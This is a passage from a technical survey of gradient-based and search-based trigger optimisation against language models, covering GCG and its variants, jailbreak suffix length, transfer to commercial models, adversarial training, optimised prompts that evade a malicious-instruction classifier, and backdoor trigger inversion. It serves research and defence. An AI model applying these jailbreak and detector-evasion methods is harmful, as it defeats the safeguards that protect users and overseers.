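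Real input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so their attack resistance is $1/0.12\approx8.3$. The counting argument allows a value as low as 1. Much of the difference may come from the greedy search, which fixes the first token before choosing the others and so can miss a combination that works only as a whole. This search needed about eight input tokens per output token, and a better one might need fewer.

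If only the number of controlled bits mattered, $\kappa_{\text{token}}/\kappa$ would equal $\log_2V/(dp)\approx0.002$. The measured ratio is about 0.005. Fort considers a factor of 2.6 a close match for such different attacks. (The earlier version of the paper, Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), put the two within a factor of 2.) But the prediction depends on $p$, and the model may well not use all 16 bits of each number, as Fort also notes. With about 6 usable bits, the two kinds of attack would have the same resistance, and with 2 bits the prediction would be off in the other direction. The comparison also covers only one model, and the real-token runs had imposed tokens in the input while the soft-token runs did not. It therefore supports the geometric explanation only weakly.

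### What ten tokens can reach

Bhargava and colleagues asked the narrower question of how often a short prefix can make the model produce one chosen next token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and placed up to ten free tokens in front. They first built prefixes of up to three tokens backwards, one token at a time. If this failed, they ran GCG with 4, 6, 8 and then 10 tokens, stopping at the first success.

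In one test, the target was the token that actually came next in the article. In another, each of the 75 tokens that the model considered most likely was the target in turn. In the hardest test, the target was a random token from the whole vocabulary.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
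| Random token | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

By the earlier definition, Falcon-7b is 10-0.03 controllable on true next tokens and 10-0.54 controllable on random ones. These are lower bounds on what is reachable. The samples also differ in size. Tests of the 7-billion-parameter models used 5,000 pairs for the true next token and 1,875 for the likely tokens, though those 1,875 came from only 25 passages. Tests of random targets used 616 pairs.

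For the true and the likely tokens, each token added to the maximum prefix length cut the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

### How the two sets of results fit together

Different targets explain most of the gap between a 97% success rate with ten tokens and Fort's finding that a single output token takes about 12. The 97% is for true next tokens, which the model would often have ranked highly anyway, so the prefix has little to change. Fort used random targets and reached 50% with 11.7 tokens, which is close to the 46% that Bhargava and colleagues reached for random targets with up to ten.

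This agreement may be partly a coincidence. Falcon-7b is a hundred times larger than Pythia-70m, and the text imposed on it was real sentences rather than random tokens. The searches also used different numbers of trials. Filling 12 positions with Fort's method takes about 600,000 trials. One GCG run by Bhargava and colleagues took about 26,000, with 768 candidates in each of 34 steps, but it used gradients to help choose the candidates.

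Targets that were already likely never needed the longest prefixes, but initial probability was otherwise a poor guide to the required length. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prefix of at most four tokens, although bit counting would suggest that unlikely targets need longer triggers because they carry more information. Copying may be one reason. If the trigger contains the target token itself, one free position supplies all the information and the others only have to induce the model to repeat it.

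Neither experiment provides much evidence about long answers, because Bhargava and colleagues tested only one output token and Fort's real-token targets stopped at four. A jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, usually targets a short affirmative opening, and the model then continues with text it can already produce. Twenty free tokens can therefore lead to hundreds of tokens of output without contradicting the count of free tokens a target needs.

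### When more tokens make a search worse

The best trigger of up to 60 tokens is at least as good as the best one of up to 25, because the higher limit still allows every shorter trigger. This isn't guaranteed if the trigger must use all 60 tokens, since no filler is perfectly neutral. But each extra position multiplies the number of possible triggers by the size of the vocabulary, so a search with a fixed number of attempts tries a smaller fraction of them.

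*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) tests a random search on Gemma-7B that changes tokens in a suffix and keeps changes that make "Sure" more likely as the first word of the answer. With a fixed budget of 1,000 iterations, both the probability of "Sure" and the attack success rate peaked at a suffix length of about 25 tokens. This budget allows an average of 40 iterations per position for a 25-token suffix, but only 17 for a 60-token suffix.

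The paper's second reason is that very long suffixes often made the model answer an unrelated request. Of the lengths tested, 60 tokens had the lowest attack success rate but not the lowest probability of "Sure". The search had partly achieved its target of making "Sure" likely, but this no longer led to the behaviour the attacker wanted.

Extra tokens can still help after one search method stops improving. In *Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a study of models that control robots, a variant of GCG stopped improving beyond 25 prefix tokens. Another method kept improving on the same task, from 34% success with 10 tokens to 69% with 48, so the models could evidently be influenced further than the GCG variant managed.

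*LARGO* (2025) found that the success rate rose steadily with suffix length at much greater lengths. Its method optimises in the model's continuous internal space and produces readable suffixes. On Llama 2-7B, it succeeded on 13.0% of harmful requests with 50 tokens, 19.5% with 100, 42.0% with 200 and 65.0% with 300. The paper suggests that further gains are possible.

These suffixes may have to be so long because they must be readable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, roughly as the number of equally likely choices per token. The 300-token suffixes had a perplexity of 22, or about 4.4 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for a free choice from 50,304 tokens. Requiring readable text therefore removes most of the choice at each position.

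The best length also depends on the target. *Chatter Attack* (2026) searches for prefixes that make a model's answers needlessly long. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solving maths problems, 20-token prefixes worked better than those of 10 or 15 tokens, and 25 or 30 tokens brought no further gain.

### Length and overfitting

A trigger that has to work on more than one request or model can also be too long, because extra tokens can fit it too closely to the requests or models used to optimise it. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) optimised one suffix on a set of training examples and tested it on new ones. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 25 tokens lowered the success rate on the new examples to 64.1%, and lengthening it to 30 lowered the rate to 45.5%. The paper interprets this as overfitting, meaning the extra tokens exploited peculiarities of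 the training examples.

Suffix length also affects transfer between models. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens did best on Llama 2, the model used for the search, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens worked better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Someone testing a single open model on a single request therefore has reason to allow more free tokens than someone who wants a trigger that transfers.

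### How many tokens of a trigger are redundant

Most GCG experiments fix the length of the suffix in advance, often at 20 tokens. To find out whether all of them contribute, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, gave every position $i$ a mask value $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the embedding of the token there. The search optimises tokens and masks together, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

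The second term rewards small mask values, so a value stays large only if its token helps the attack. The method deletes tokens whose value falls below a threshold and restores them if the deletion increases the loss.

On two Llama 2 models and Vicuna-7B, this removed an average of 4.1% of the tokens in 20-token GCG suffixes (about one token) and 7.5% in 30-token ones (about two). The average success rate stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones, a difference within the margin of error. In the most extreme example, the method cut a suffix from 30 tokens to 18.

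Most tokens in a finished GCG suffix contribute to its effect, although Mu and colleagues emphasise the redundant ones. This does not show that a target needs 20 tokens, because their method only shortens the suffix that the search is working on, and a completely different suffix of ten tokens might also succeed. In the same experiments, ordinary GCG's success rate rose by only four percentage points when the suffix grew from 20 to 30 tokens, and with 50 requests per model, even that may be due to chance. Each token in a trigger can therefore be necessary to that trigger even when a shorter one works almost as well.

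### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

The number of free tokens also matters for defence. In adversarial training, developers search for triggers against their own model and then train it to refuse despite them. Long triggers take more time and memory to find, so it would be useful if training on short ones were enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a model needs training on suffixes of length order $\sqrt M$ to resist suffixes of length order $M$.

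The proof is for a much simpler system, a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. Its input contains $N$ examples of a linear relationship, each a vector $x$ with a number $y=w\cdot x$, and the transformer has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and can shift each of their vectors by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. These shifted examples correspond to the suffix tokens.

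In the bound on the squared error, the strength of the attack appears through a quantity $\psi(M)$ proportional to $M^2/(N+M)^2$. Training against an attack makes the model rely less on the examples, so its weights shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\psi(M_{\text{train}})$. The squared error contains these weights squared, but $\psi(M_{\text{test}})$ only once. If both suffixes are short compared with $N$, this part of the error is therefore proportional to

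$$\frac{\psi(M_{\text{test}})}{\psi(M_{\text{train}})^2}\;\propto\;\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2/N^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4/N^4}=N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

The bound stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, so the training suffixes only have to double in length when the test suffixes become four times as long.

The result describes how the bound scales, but the error may still be large. The factor $N^2$ can make the bound very large, and the result is stated only up to constants, so it doesn't show that training on 11 adversarial tokens is enough to defend against 120. The attacker in the proof also succeeds by causing any wrong number, whereas a jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer.

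Fu and colleagues therefore tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model against GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack also used GCG, its success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training against 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token attack suffixes. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

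These correlations are consistent with the theory but do not single out the square root, since any quantity that grows with the attack's length and shrinks with the training length would correlate similarly with success. Some of the long suffixes may also have failed because they were harder to optimise, as in the fixed-budget experiments, rather than because training had made the model robust to them.

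The relationship was less consistent for attacks not used in training. For two other suffix searches, BEAST and GCQ, it was clear in some models and absent in others. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the correlation for GCQ was zero. Two further methods almost never succeeded after adversarial training, so the relationship could not be measured for them.

Longer training suffixes did not help against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. Training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 42%, but after training on 50-token suffixes the rate was 55%.

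## Searching for the tokens of a trigger

Once a searcher has settled on the free positions and the target, finding a trigger means choosing from a finite list. With $k$ free positions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the list has $V^k$ entries, far too many to try one by one. The best entry $u^*$ is the one with the lowest loss. If the target is an output string $y$, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of its probability after the whole input $x(u)$:

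$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in\mathcal V^k}\mathcal L(u),\qquad \mathcal L(u)=-\log P\big(y\mid x(u)\big)$$

Most methods start from an initial trigger and improve it step by step. The loss that guides them can be replaced with one defined on internal states without changing the search.

### Why the gradient only gives an estimate

Even changing a single token of a 20-token trigger offers about a million alternatives. Testing each would take a million forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) for one step of the search. The gradient provides an estimate for all of them at once. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $t$, then replacing token $a$ there with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly

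$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx g_t\cdot\big(W_E[b]-W_E[a]\big)$$

where $W_E[b]$ is the embedding of $b$. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector contains the product $g_t\cdot W_E[b]$ for every token $b$. The other term is the same for all candidates, so these products are enough to rank them.

This formula is the first term of a Taylor series and is accurate only for small steps. The gradient describes the effect of mixing in a little of another token, whereas a swap replaces the old token completely. Over that distance the slope may flatten or reverse. Li and colleagues compared the predicted order of candidates with the true one in 640 samples from GCG's shortlists and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. A search therefore has to check candidates with forward passes before accepting one.

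### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

GCG combines the cheap estimate with the exact check. Each iteration has five steps:

1. **Gradient.** One forward and one backward pass give a table with a row for each free position and a column for each token in the vocabulary.
2. **Shortlist.** For each free position, the search keeps the $K$ tokens with the most negative entries.
3. **Random swaps.** It makes $B$ copies of the current trigger. In each copy it picks a free position at random and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
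4. **Evaluation.** A forward pass gives the true loss of each copy.
5. **Selection.** The copy with the lowest loss becomes the current trigger.

The free positions don't have to be next to each other or at the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues used 20 free positions, $K=256$, $B=512$ and 500 iterations. With these settings, the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, each iteration tests at most 512 of them, and the whole run takes 256,000 evaluations. The best copy replaces the current trigger even if its loss is higher, so it makes sense to record the best trigger found so far.

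Because GCG evaluates candidates by their true losses, errors in the gradient slow the search but do not corrupt the result. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

### A toy iteration

Suppose that the request is "Name a French river", followed by three free positions, 8 to 10, which all contain "!" at first. The target is an answer that begins with "Loire". The model gives this word a probability of 5%, so the loss is $-\ln 0.05\approx3.00$. All numbers here are invented, and embeddings have only two entries:

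| Token | Embedding | Estimate at 8, $g=(-0.4,-0.2)$ | Estimate at 9, $g=(-0.1,-0.5)$ | Estimate at 10, $g=(0.2,-0.3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "!" | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "valley" | $(2,1)$ | **−1.0** | **−0.7** | 0.1 |
| "castle" | $(1,1)$ | −0.6 | **−0.6** | −0.1 |
| "wine" | $(0,1)$ | −0.2 | −0.5 | **−0.3** |
| "Paris" | $(-1,0)$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | **−0.2** |
| "seven" | $(5,0)$ | **−2.0** | −0.5 | 1.0 |

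With $K=2$, the shortlists consist of the entries in bold. Let $B=4$, and suppose that the random draw produces these swaps:

| Swap | Estimated loss | True loss | Probability of "Loire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seven" at 8 | 1.00 | 3.51 | 3% |
| "valley" at 8 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 8% |
| "valley" at 9 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 15% |
| "wine" at 10 | 2.70 | 2.81 | 6% |

The swap with the best estimate is "seven" at position 8, but it makes the target less likely. GCG picks "valley" at position 9, and the next iteration starts from "! valley !" with new gradients. Making both "valley" swaps at once would be risky, because each estimate and each check applies only if the other tokens stay the same.

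### Faster-GCG

In the example, the token wrongly ranked first, "seven" at position 8, has the embedding furthest from that of "!", where the estimate is least reliable. Faster-GCG therefore adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times this distance when it ranks the shortlist. With $\lambda=0.4$, the score of "seven" rises from −2.0 to 0 and that of "valley" from −1.0 to about −0.1, so "valley" now has the lower score and moves ahead. Li and colleagues found that the penalty raised the agreement between predicted and true order from 0.044 to 0.285.

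A somewhat better ranking makes it worthwhile to test the top candidates more often. GCG draws evenly from the shortlist, whereas Faster-GCG draws the token of rank $r$ with a probability proportional to $(K+1-r)^{1/\tau}$. With $K=32$ and $\tau=0.1$, the first token is about 27 times as likely to be drawn as the tenth. Faster-GCG also keeps a list of the suffixes it has tested and skips them. In GCG, about 6% of tests were repeats. Without the list, Faster-GCG's success rate on Llama 2-7B fell from 66.0% to 42.2%, below GCG's 58.2%, presumably because the narrower draw kept returning to the same suffixes.

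On Llama 2-7B, Faster-GCG with 32,000 evaluations did as well as GCG with 256,000 (66.0% against 65.5%) and took 7 minutes instead of 49. With 256,000 evaluations, Faster-GCG reached only 67.2%, so it mainly helps when computing time is limited. Across five models, with 32,000 evaluations each, Faster-GCG averaged 69.5% and GCG 65.8%. Li and colleagues' best reported average, 78.1%, comes from a variant that also doubles the trigger to 40 tokens and moves it in front of the request, so better search explains only part of that result.

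### Searching through mixtures of tokens

Other methods do not require every intermediate step to consist of real tokens, so they can use ordinary gradient descent and change all positions at once.

PEZ, which Akar reproduces in his thesis, keeps a continuous vector at each free position. In each step, it finds the real embedding nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those embeddings, and applies it to the continuous vectors. Small updates can therefore add up until the token changes. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, two tokens lie at 0 and 1, and the continuous value is 0.35. PEZ computes the gradient at 0, the nearest token. If each update adds 0.1, the value becomes 0.45 and then 0.55, which is closer to 1, so PEZ switches to that token. But it does not compare the losses before and after the switch, so it has no protection against a false estimate like the one for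 "seven".

GBDA and SODA soften the one-hot vectors instead. Each free position has a list $z$ with one score per token, and the model receives the mixture

$$\hat h=\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau),\qquad \hat e=\hat h\,W_E$$

A small $\tau$ makes the mixture almost one-hot. GBDA adds random noise to the scores (the "Gumbel-softmax" trick), so that they define a probability distribution over triggers. It then minimises the average loss of samples from this distribution. The searcher can draw many triggers from the optimised distribution and test them.

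SODA, the method that Skapars and colleagues used to recover inputs from logits, starts with all scores at zero, which gives an equal mixture of the whole vocabulary. It updates the scores with a modified version of Adam, a common form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients. After every step, it shrinks all scores towards zero and checks whether the highest-scoring tokens solve the task. It also clears the running averages at regular intervals and, less often, restarts from random scores. Softening alone recovered 23.4% of inputs, about as many as plain gradient descent on embeddings (24.6%), while the full method recovered 79.5%. Removing only the shrinking step from the full method reduced recovery to 20.0%.

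Whether mixtures work better than single swaps depends on the target:

| Method | Eliciting an exact string from Vicuna-7B | Recovering an input from logits | Recovering an input from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| PEZ | 0% | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GBDA | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| SODA | not tested | 79.5% | 3.6% |

The first column comes from Zou and colleagues and the others from Skapars and colleagues. A full set of logits gives gradient descent a detailed signal, but with text alone, SODA's lead over GCG shrinks to two percentage points.

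### Searching without gradients

Random search, the method used in the suffix-length tests on Gemma-7B, works without access to the weights. It needs only a service that returns the loss or the probability of the first answer token. A language model can also propose the changes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for harmless prompts about animal preferences using a method called OPRO, which shows a language model the 20 best prompts so far and asks for eight new ones, up to a total of 400. Such a search can find only prompts that the proposing model would write.

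Comparing PAL with RAL shows most clearly how much the gradient helps. PAL is a variant of GCG with small changes to how it samples candidates, and RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) tested both in a comparison of 14 search methods. PAL had an average rank of about 3 and RAL about 5, so the gradient does help. But RAL was about level with GCG, which uses gradients and had an average rank of 4.5. This fits the very low agreement that Li and colleagues measured. Their figure covers only the order of tokens within the shortlist, while the gap between PAL and RAL shows that gradients still have some value for choosing which tokens get onto it.

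### Which methods lead

The developers of most new methods claim to beat GCG, but they test on different models, with different targets and budgets. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave all 14 methods the same loss, 20 random starting tokens and the same compute limit, roughly that of one original GCG run. They ran each method 45 times on each of four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, and ranked it by the lowest loss it reached.

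PAL came first and MAC second, with an average rank of about 3.5. MAC is GCG with momentum, which averages the gradient over several steps. PAL beat GCG by more than the 1.48 ranks needed for statistical significance, but MAC did not. PEZ, GBDA and methods that build the trigger from left to right did worse, although some left-to-right methods are designed to stop after less than a tenth of the allowed computation. HotFlip came last by a wide margin. The ranking was similar when Ben-Tov and Sharif scored the harmfulness of the answers instead of the loss (correlation 0.90) and when the task was to push planted passages to the top of a search engine's results (0.94).

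The comparison did not include Faster-GCG or SODA, and it did not tune each method's settings for each model. On current evidence, GCG variants are the safest choice for forcing an output string, and SODA is the safest for recovering a short input from logits. This may change quickly. In *Claudini* (2026), a language-model agent writes new search algorithms, tests them with a fixed budget and trigger length, and uses the results to design the next ones.

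### Starting tokens and target text

A search also depends on its starting point, which is commonly a string of exclamation marks or random tokens. I-GCG instead starts from a trigger that already worked on easier requests, and it also changes the target text. In Li and colleagues' tests, these changes raised the success rate from GCG's 58.2% to 89.6% on Llama 2-7B, but I-GCG lowered it from 77.9% to 58.2% on Qwen3.5-4B, a model released in 2026.

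The target text has to fit the purpose. If the target is only "Sure", a trigger such as "Never mind, tell me a joke" may produce it without getting the model to address the request. Zou and colleagues therefore used target phrases that repeat the request in affirmative form.

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much such choices matter by changing one at a time in attacks on Gemma-3-12B. They optimised each suffix on one request and scored it on 100 others. Changing the loss did not consistently improve the score. Replacing the stock affirmative phrase with text from a version of the model that no longer refused raised the median score by more than half. Starting from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median, but results varied more between runs. A handwritten template around the request scored highest, mainly because of the template itself rather than the tokens the search had found.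 An attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about a search method unless the same prompt with unoptimised tokens serves as a baseline.

### One trigger for many requests and models

A universal trigger works with many different imposed requests. To find one, the search adds up the losses over $m$ requests $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{univ}}(u)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal L_j\big(x^{(j)},u\big)$$

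GCG needs only two changes to optimise one trigger for many requests. It shortlists candidates using the sum of the gradients from all requests, with large gradients scaled down so that no single request dominates, and it selects among them using the sum of the true losses. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the trigger worked on all previous ones. A suffix optimised this way on 25 harmful requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2-7B. In a separate test, where each suffix was optimised for a single request, the rate was 56%. Optimising for many requests can thus make a trigger stronger as well as more general.

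Training on many requests isn't always necessary. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, GCG suffixes optimised on one model and one request tend to work on other models and requests. Some suffixes transfer much better than others, which is related to how they draw attention.

The sum can also run over several models. If they share a tokenizer, their gradients have the same columns and the search can add them directly. Success on the training models does not guarantee transfer to others. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models, the loss fell throughout the run, but success on commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second. Suffixes optimised on all four models did better on GPT-3.5 than those optimised on two Vicuna models (47.4% against 34.3%), but worse on GPT-4 (29.1% against 34.5%). Transfer to the GPT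 models may have been unusually easy because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers. Li and colleagues report that suffixes from Faster-GCG transferred better than those from GCG in newer tests on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Penalties for unnatural text

Triggers from an unrestricted search usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out and hard to interpret. A searcher who wants readable text can add a fluency penalty, the average surprise of the trigger's tokens to a language model:

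$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L+\mu\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}-\log p(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})$$

If $\mu=0.1$, a trigger with an average surprise of 10 has a penalty of 1.0, and one with an average surprise of 4 has a penalty of 0.4. The search then selects the second, more natural trigger unless its original loss is more than 0.6 higher than the other's.

The penalty helps most when the text being sought is natural. It raised the share of inputs that Skapars and colleagues recovered from 95.7% to 98.1% when the inputs resembled the model's training data, but lowered it from 79.5% to 75.3% for random token sequences. Akar instead uses another language model to rewrite the trigger as readable text halfway through the search, then continues the search from the rewritten trigger.

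### What optimised prompts look like

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied optimised prompts with harmless content. For each ordinary prompt, they used GCG to find a second prompt that led the model to give similar probabilities to the same continuations. They measured the remaining difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model with whole-word tokens, trained on children's stories.

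To find out which tokens matter, they removed one at a time and measured how much the divergence grew. One token, often a punctuation mark, usually accounted for most of the effect. In one 20-token prompt from the story model, removing the final full stop raised the divergence by 16.2, while removing the next most influential token raised it by only 2.8. Ordinary prompts also depend heavily on punctuation and nouns. Tokens with small effects can still matter. In experiments, Mask-GCG could delete only about one token in 20 from jailbreak suffixes, where the attack has to overcome a refusal and small contributions may decide the outcome.

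Optimised prompts contained more tokens that are rare in the training data and used the vocabulary more evenly than the original prompts. On a scale where 1 means that all tokens are equally frequent, they scored 0.93 in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 0.80 for the originals. Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens give the search a stronger signal because the model has had less training on them. A simpler possible explanation is that most entries in a vocabulary are rare in ordinary text, so a search with no preference for common tokens will mostly pick rare ones.

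Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few entries of the last token's activations, and these distinguished optimised prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy. The same method performed close to chance at telling ordinary prompts from random ones, so it was detecting more than gibberish. In chat-trained models, the predictions read from each layer were similar for optimised and ordinary prompts in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few.

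The group had expected optimised prompts to depend on a fragile set of activations, but setting the most distinctive ones to zero disturbed both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. They propose using the classifiers to flag suspicious inputs before the model has finished processing them. This may work against searchers who don't know about the detector, but those who do can optimise their prompts to evade it too, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did with a separate classifier for malicious instructions. A single optimised trigger got most new examples past that classifier.

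### Found and planted triggers

All the triggers described so far work on models that nobody has tampered with. A planted trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan trigger, is a phrase that someone has trained the model to react to, for example by adding poisoned examples to its training data. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally. Defenders who suspect a backdoor can use the same methods to search for the phrase, a process called trigger inversion.

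Finding a trigger does not prove that a model has a backdoor. An unaltered model also has triggers for many outputs, and the search may find one of those instead of the planted phrase. Skapars and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing SODA on a public benchmark model whose planted triggers are known. SODA recovered six of them exactly, each in under 1,000 iterations.

Short phrases are easier to reconstruct. *CSO-LLM* (2026) searched for planted triggers in text classifiers built on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models. Several older methods found a one-token trigger in some models but not others. The paper's own discrete search did best by far, and its lead was especially large for a three-token trigger.

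A planted trigger can be a feature of the writing rather than a fixed phrase. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) also considers backdoors that react to a biblical style or a particular sentence structure, which no single string of tokens captures. Its defence uses a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to generate texts containing likely triggers, then trains the suspect classifier on these and clean texts to break the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour.

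## Optimising tokens towards a chosen internal state

Only the loss has to change for GCG to target an internal state instead of an output string. The algorithm still uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, samples from the shortlist at random and computes the exact loss for each sampled swap, but the loss now compares vectors inside the model. The researcher has to choose which layers and positions to include in the loss, how to measure distance, and whether the trigger should work on one prompt or many.

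### Losses on internal states

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, give a general form of such a loss and call their method Subspace Rerouting (SSR):

$$\mathcal L(u)=\sum_k w_k\,d_k\big(e_k(u),\,E_k\big)$$

Here $e_k(u)$ is an internal value of the model that depends on the trigger $u$, such as a residual-stream vector or a head's attention weights. $E_k$ is the set of values the searcher would accept, $d_k$ measures the distance from $e_k(u)$ to that set, and $w_k$ is a weight. $E_k$ can be a single vector or a large region, such as all states that a classifier assigns to a chosen class.

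The measure of distance determines which states count as close. Suppose again that the target state is $(3,1)$ and that the direction for German is $(1,0)$:

| State | Squared distance from $(3,1)$ | Projection on $(1,0)$ | Cosine with $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2.9,\ 1.2)$ | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.92 |
| $(5.8,\ 2.4)$ | 9.80 | 5.8 | 0.92 |
| $(3.4,\ -2.0)$ | 9.16 | 3.4 | 0.86 |

Only the first state is close by squared distance. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length, so it is the same for the first two states. If the loss requires a projection of at least 3, the second and third states meet the requirement and the first falls just short. In a real model, squared distance also penalises changes in thousands of entries that may have nothing to do with the behaviour. A projection loss doesn't constrain those entries, so the trigger may change much else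 too.

Because of the causal order, a state before the first free position adds only a constant to the loss, so Winninger and colleagues require every position in the loss to be at or after that point. With a three-token suffix after "Name a French river", this leaves positions 8 to 15. The suffix's own positions, 8 to 10, are a poor choice if the target comes from a run without a suffix, because that run has no corresponding states. The closing template tokens exist in both runs, are the same for every request and come directly before the answer. Akar therefore uses them, and avoids positions in the answer because the answer's tokens vary from run to run.

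The suffix does shift the template tokens to later positions, so even a meaningless suffix can create some distance from the target.

Targets in early layers save time because each forward pass can stop at the deepest target layer. Some of Winninger and colleagues' searches ran only a third of the model. But later layers can undo a change made in an early one, so most methods sum the loss over several layers.

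### How ActGCG works

Akar's method, ActGCG, tests whether text can reproduce the effect of a steering vector. It first makes the target without any trigger. For each of four layers, it runs the plain prompt, adds $\alpha v^{(\ell)}$ to the state at every closing template token, and records the resulting states $t_j^{(\ell)}$. It then appends 20 free tokens to the prompt and minimises

$$\mathcal L(u)=\sum_{\ell\in\Lambda}\sum_{j\in T}\big\|h_j^{(\ell)}(x(u))-t_j^{(\ell)}\big\|^2$$

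where $\Lambda$ contains the four layers and $T$ the closing template tokens. The search runs for 250 steps and tests 512 candidates in each.

In Gemma-2-2B, the five closing tokens at four layers give 20 target states of 2,304 numbers each, or about 46,000 numbers in total. Twenty free tokens can encode fewer than 400 bits, so the search can be expected to find an approximate match at best. The sum is also unweighted, so layers with longer vectors tend to count for more.

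### Answering in German

Akar tested ActGCG on 30 English prompts with $\alpha=2$. He counted an answer as German if a language-detection program identified it as German and it was not merely repetitive. The table also includes universal suffixes, which he optimised on 20 prompts together and then tested on 30 new ones:

| Model | Layers in the loss | One suffix per prompt | Universal suffix, training prompts | Universal suffix, new prompts |
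|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10, 14, 18, 22 of 26 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10, 13, 16, 20 of 28 | 96.7% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12, 16, 20, 24 of 28 | 100% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14, 18, 22, 28 of 36 | 96.7% | not tested | not tested |

ActGCG's suffixes succeeded on 26 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 29 on Qwen3-1.7B. On Gemma-2-2B, the steering vector they were optimised to imitate succeeded on 27. Ordinary GCG, with the German for "Here is my answer in German" as its target, succeeded on 11 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 25 on Qwen3-1.7B. But Akar tried only one target sentence for GCG, and another might have worked better.

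He also ran the cosine loss from SSR on Gemma-2-2B. It succeeded on 12 prompts when the loss included only the last template token and on 16 when it included all the template tokens. Using more positions and using squared distance both seem to help, at least on this model.

Akar shows the remaining loss only in graphs. For a universal suffix, the loss fell quickly at first and changed little after about 100 steps. He also tested suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Longer suffixes could raise the success rate, but going beyond 20 tokens brought little improvement for the extra computation.

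The strength of the steering vector mattered more. With $\alpha=1$, success fell to 53.3% on Gemma-2-2B and 80.0% on Qwen3-1.7B.

Universal suffixes usually transferred better to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones. On the training prompts, the suffix from Qwen3-1.7B worked in 95% of cases on Qwen2.5-1.5B and in 60% on Qwen3-4B. The suffix from Gemma-2-2B worked in 65% on Gemma-1.1-2B but in only 5% on Gemma-2-9B.

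### Rewriting the suffix as readable text

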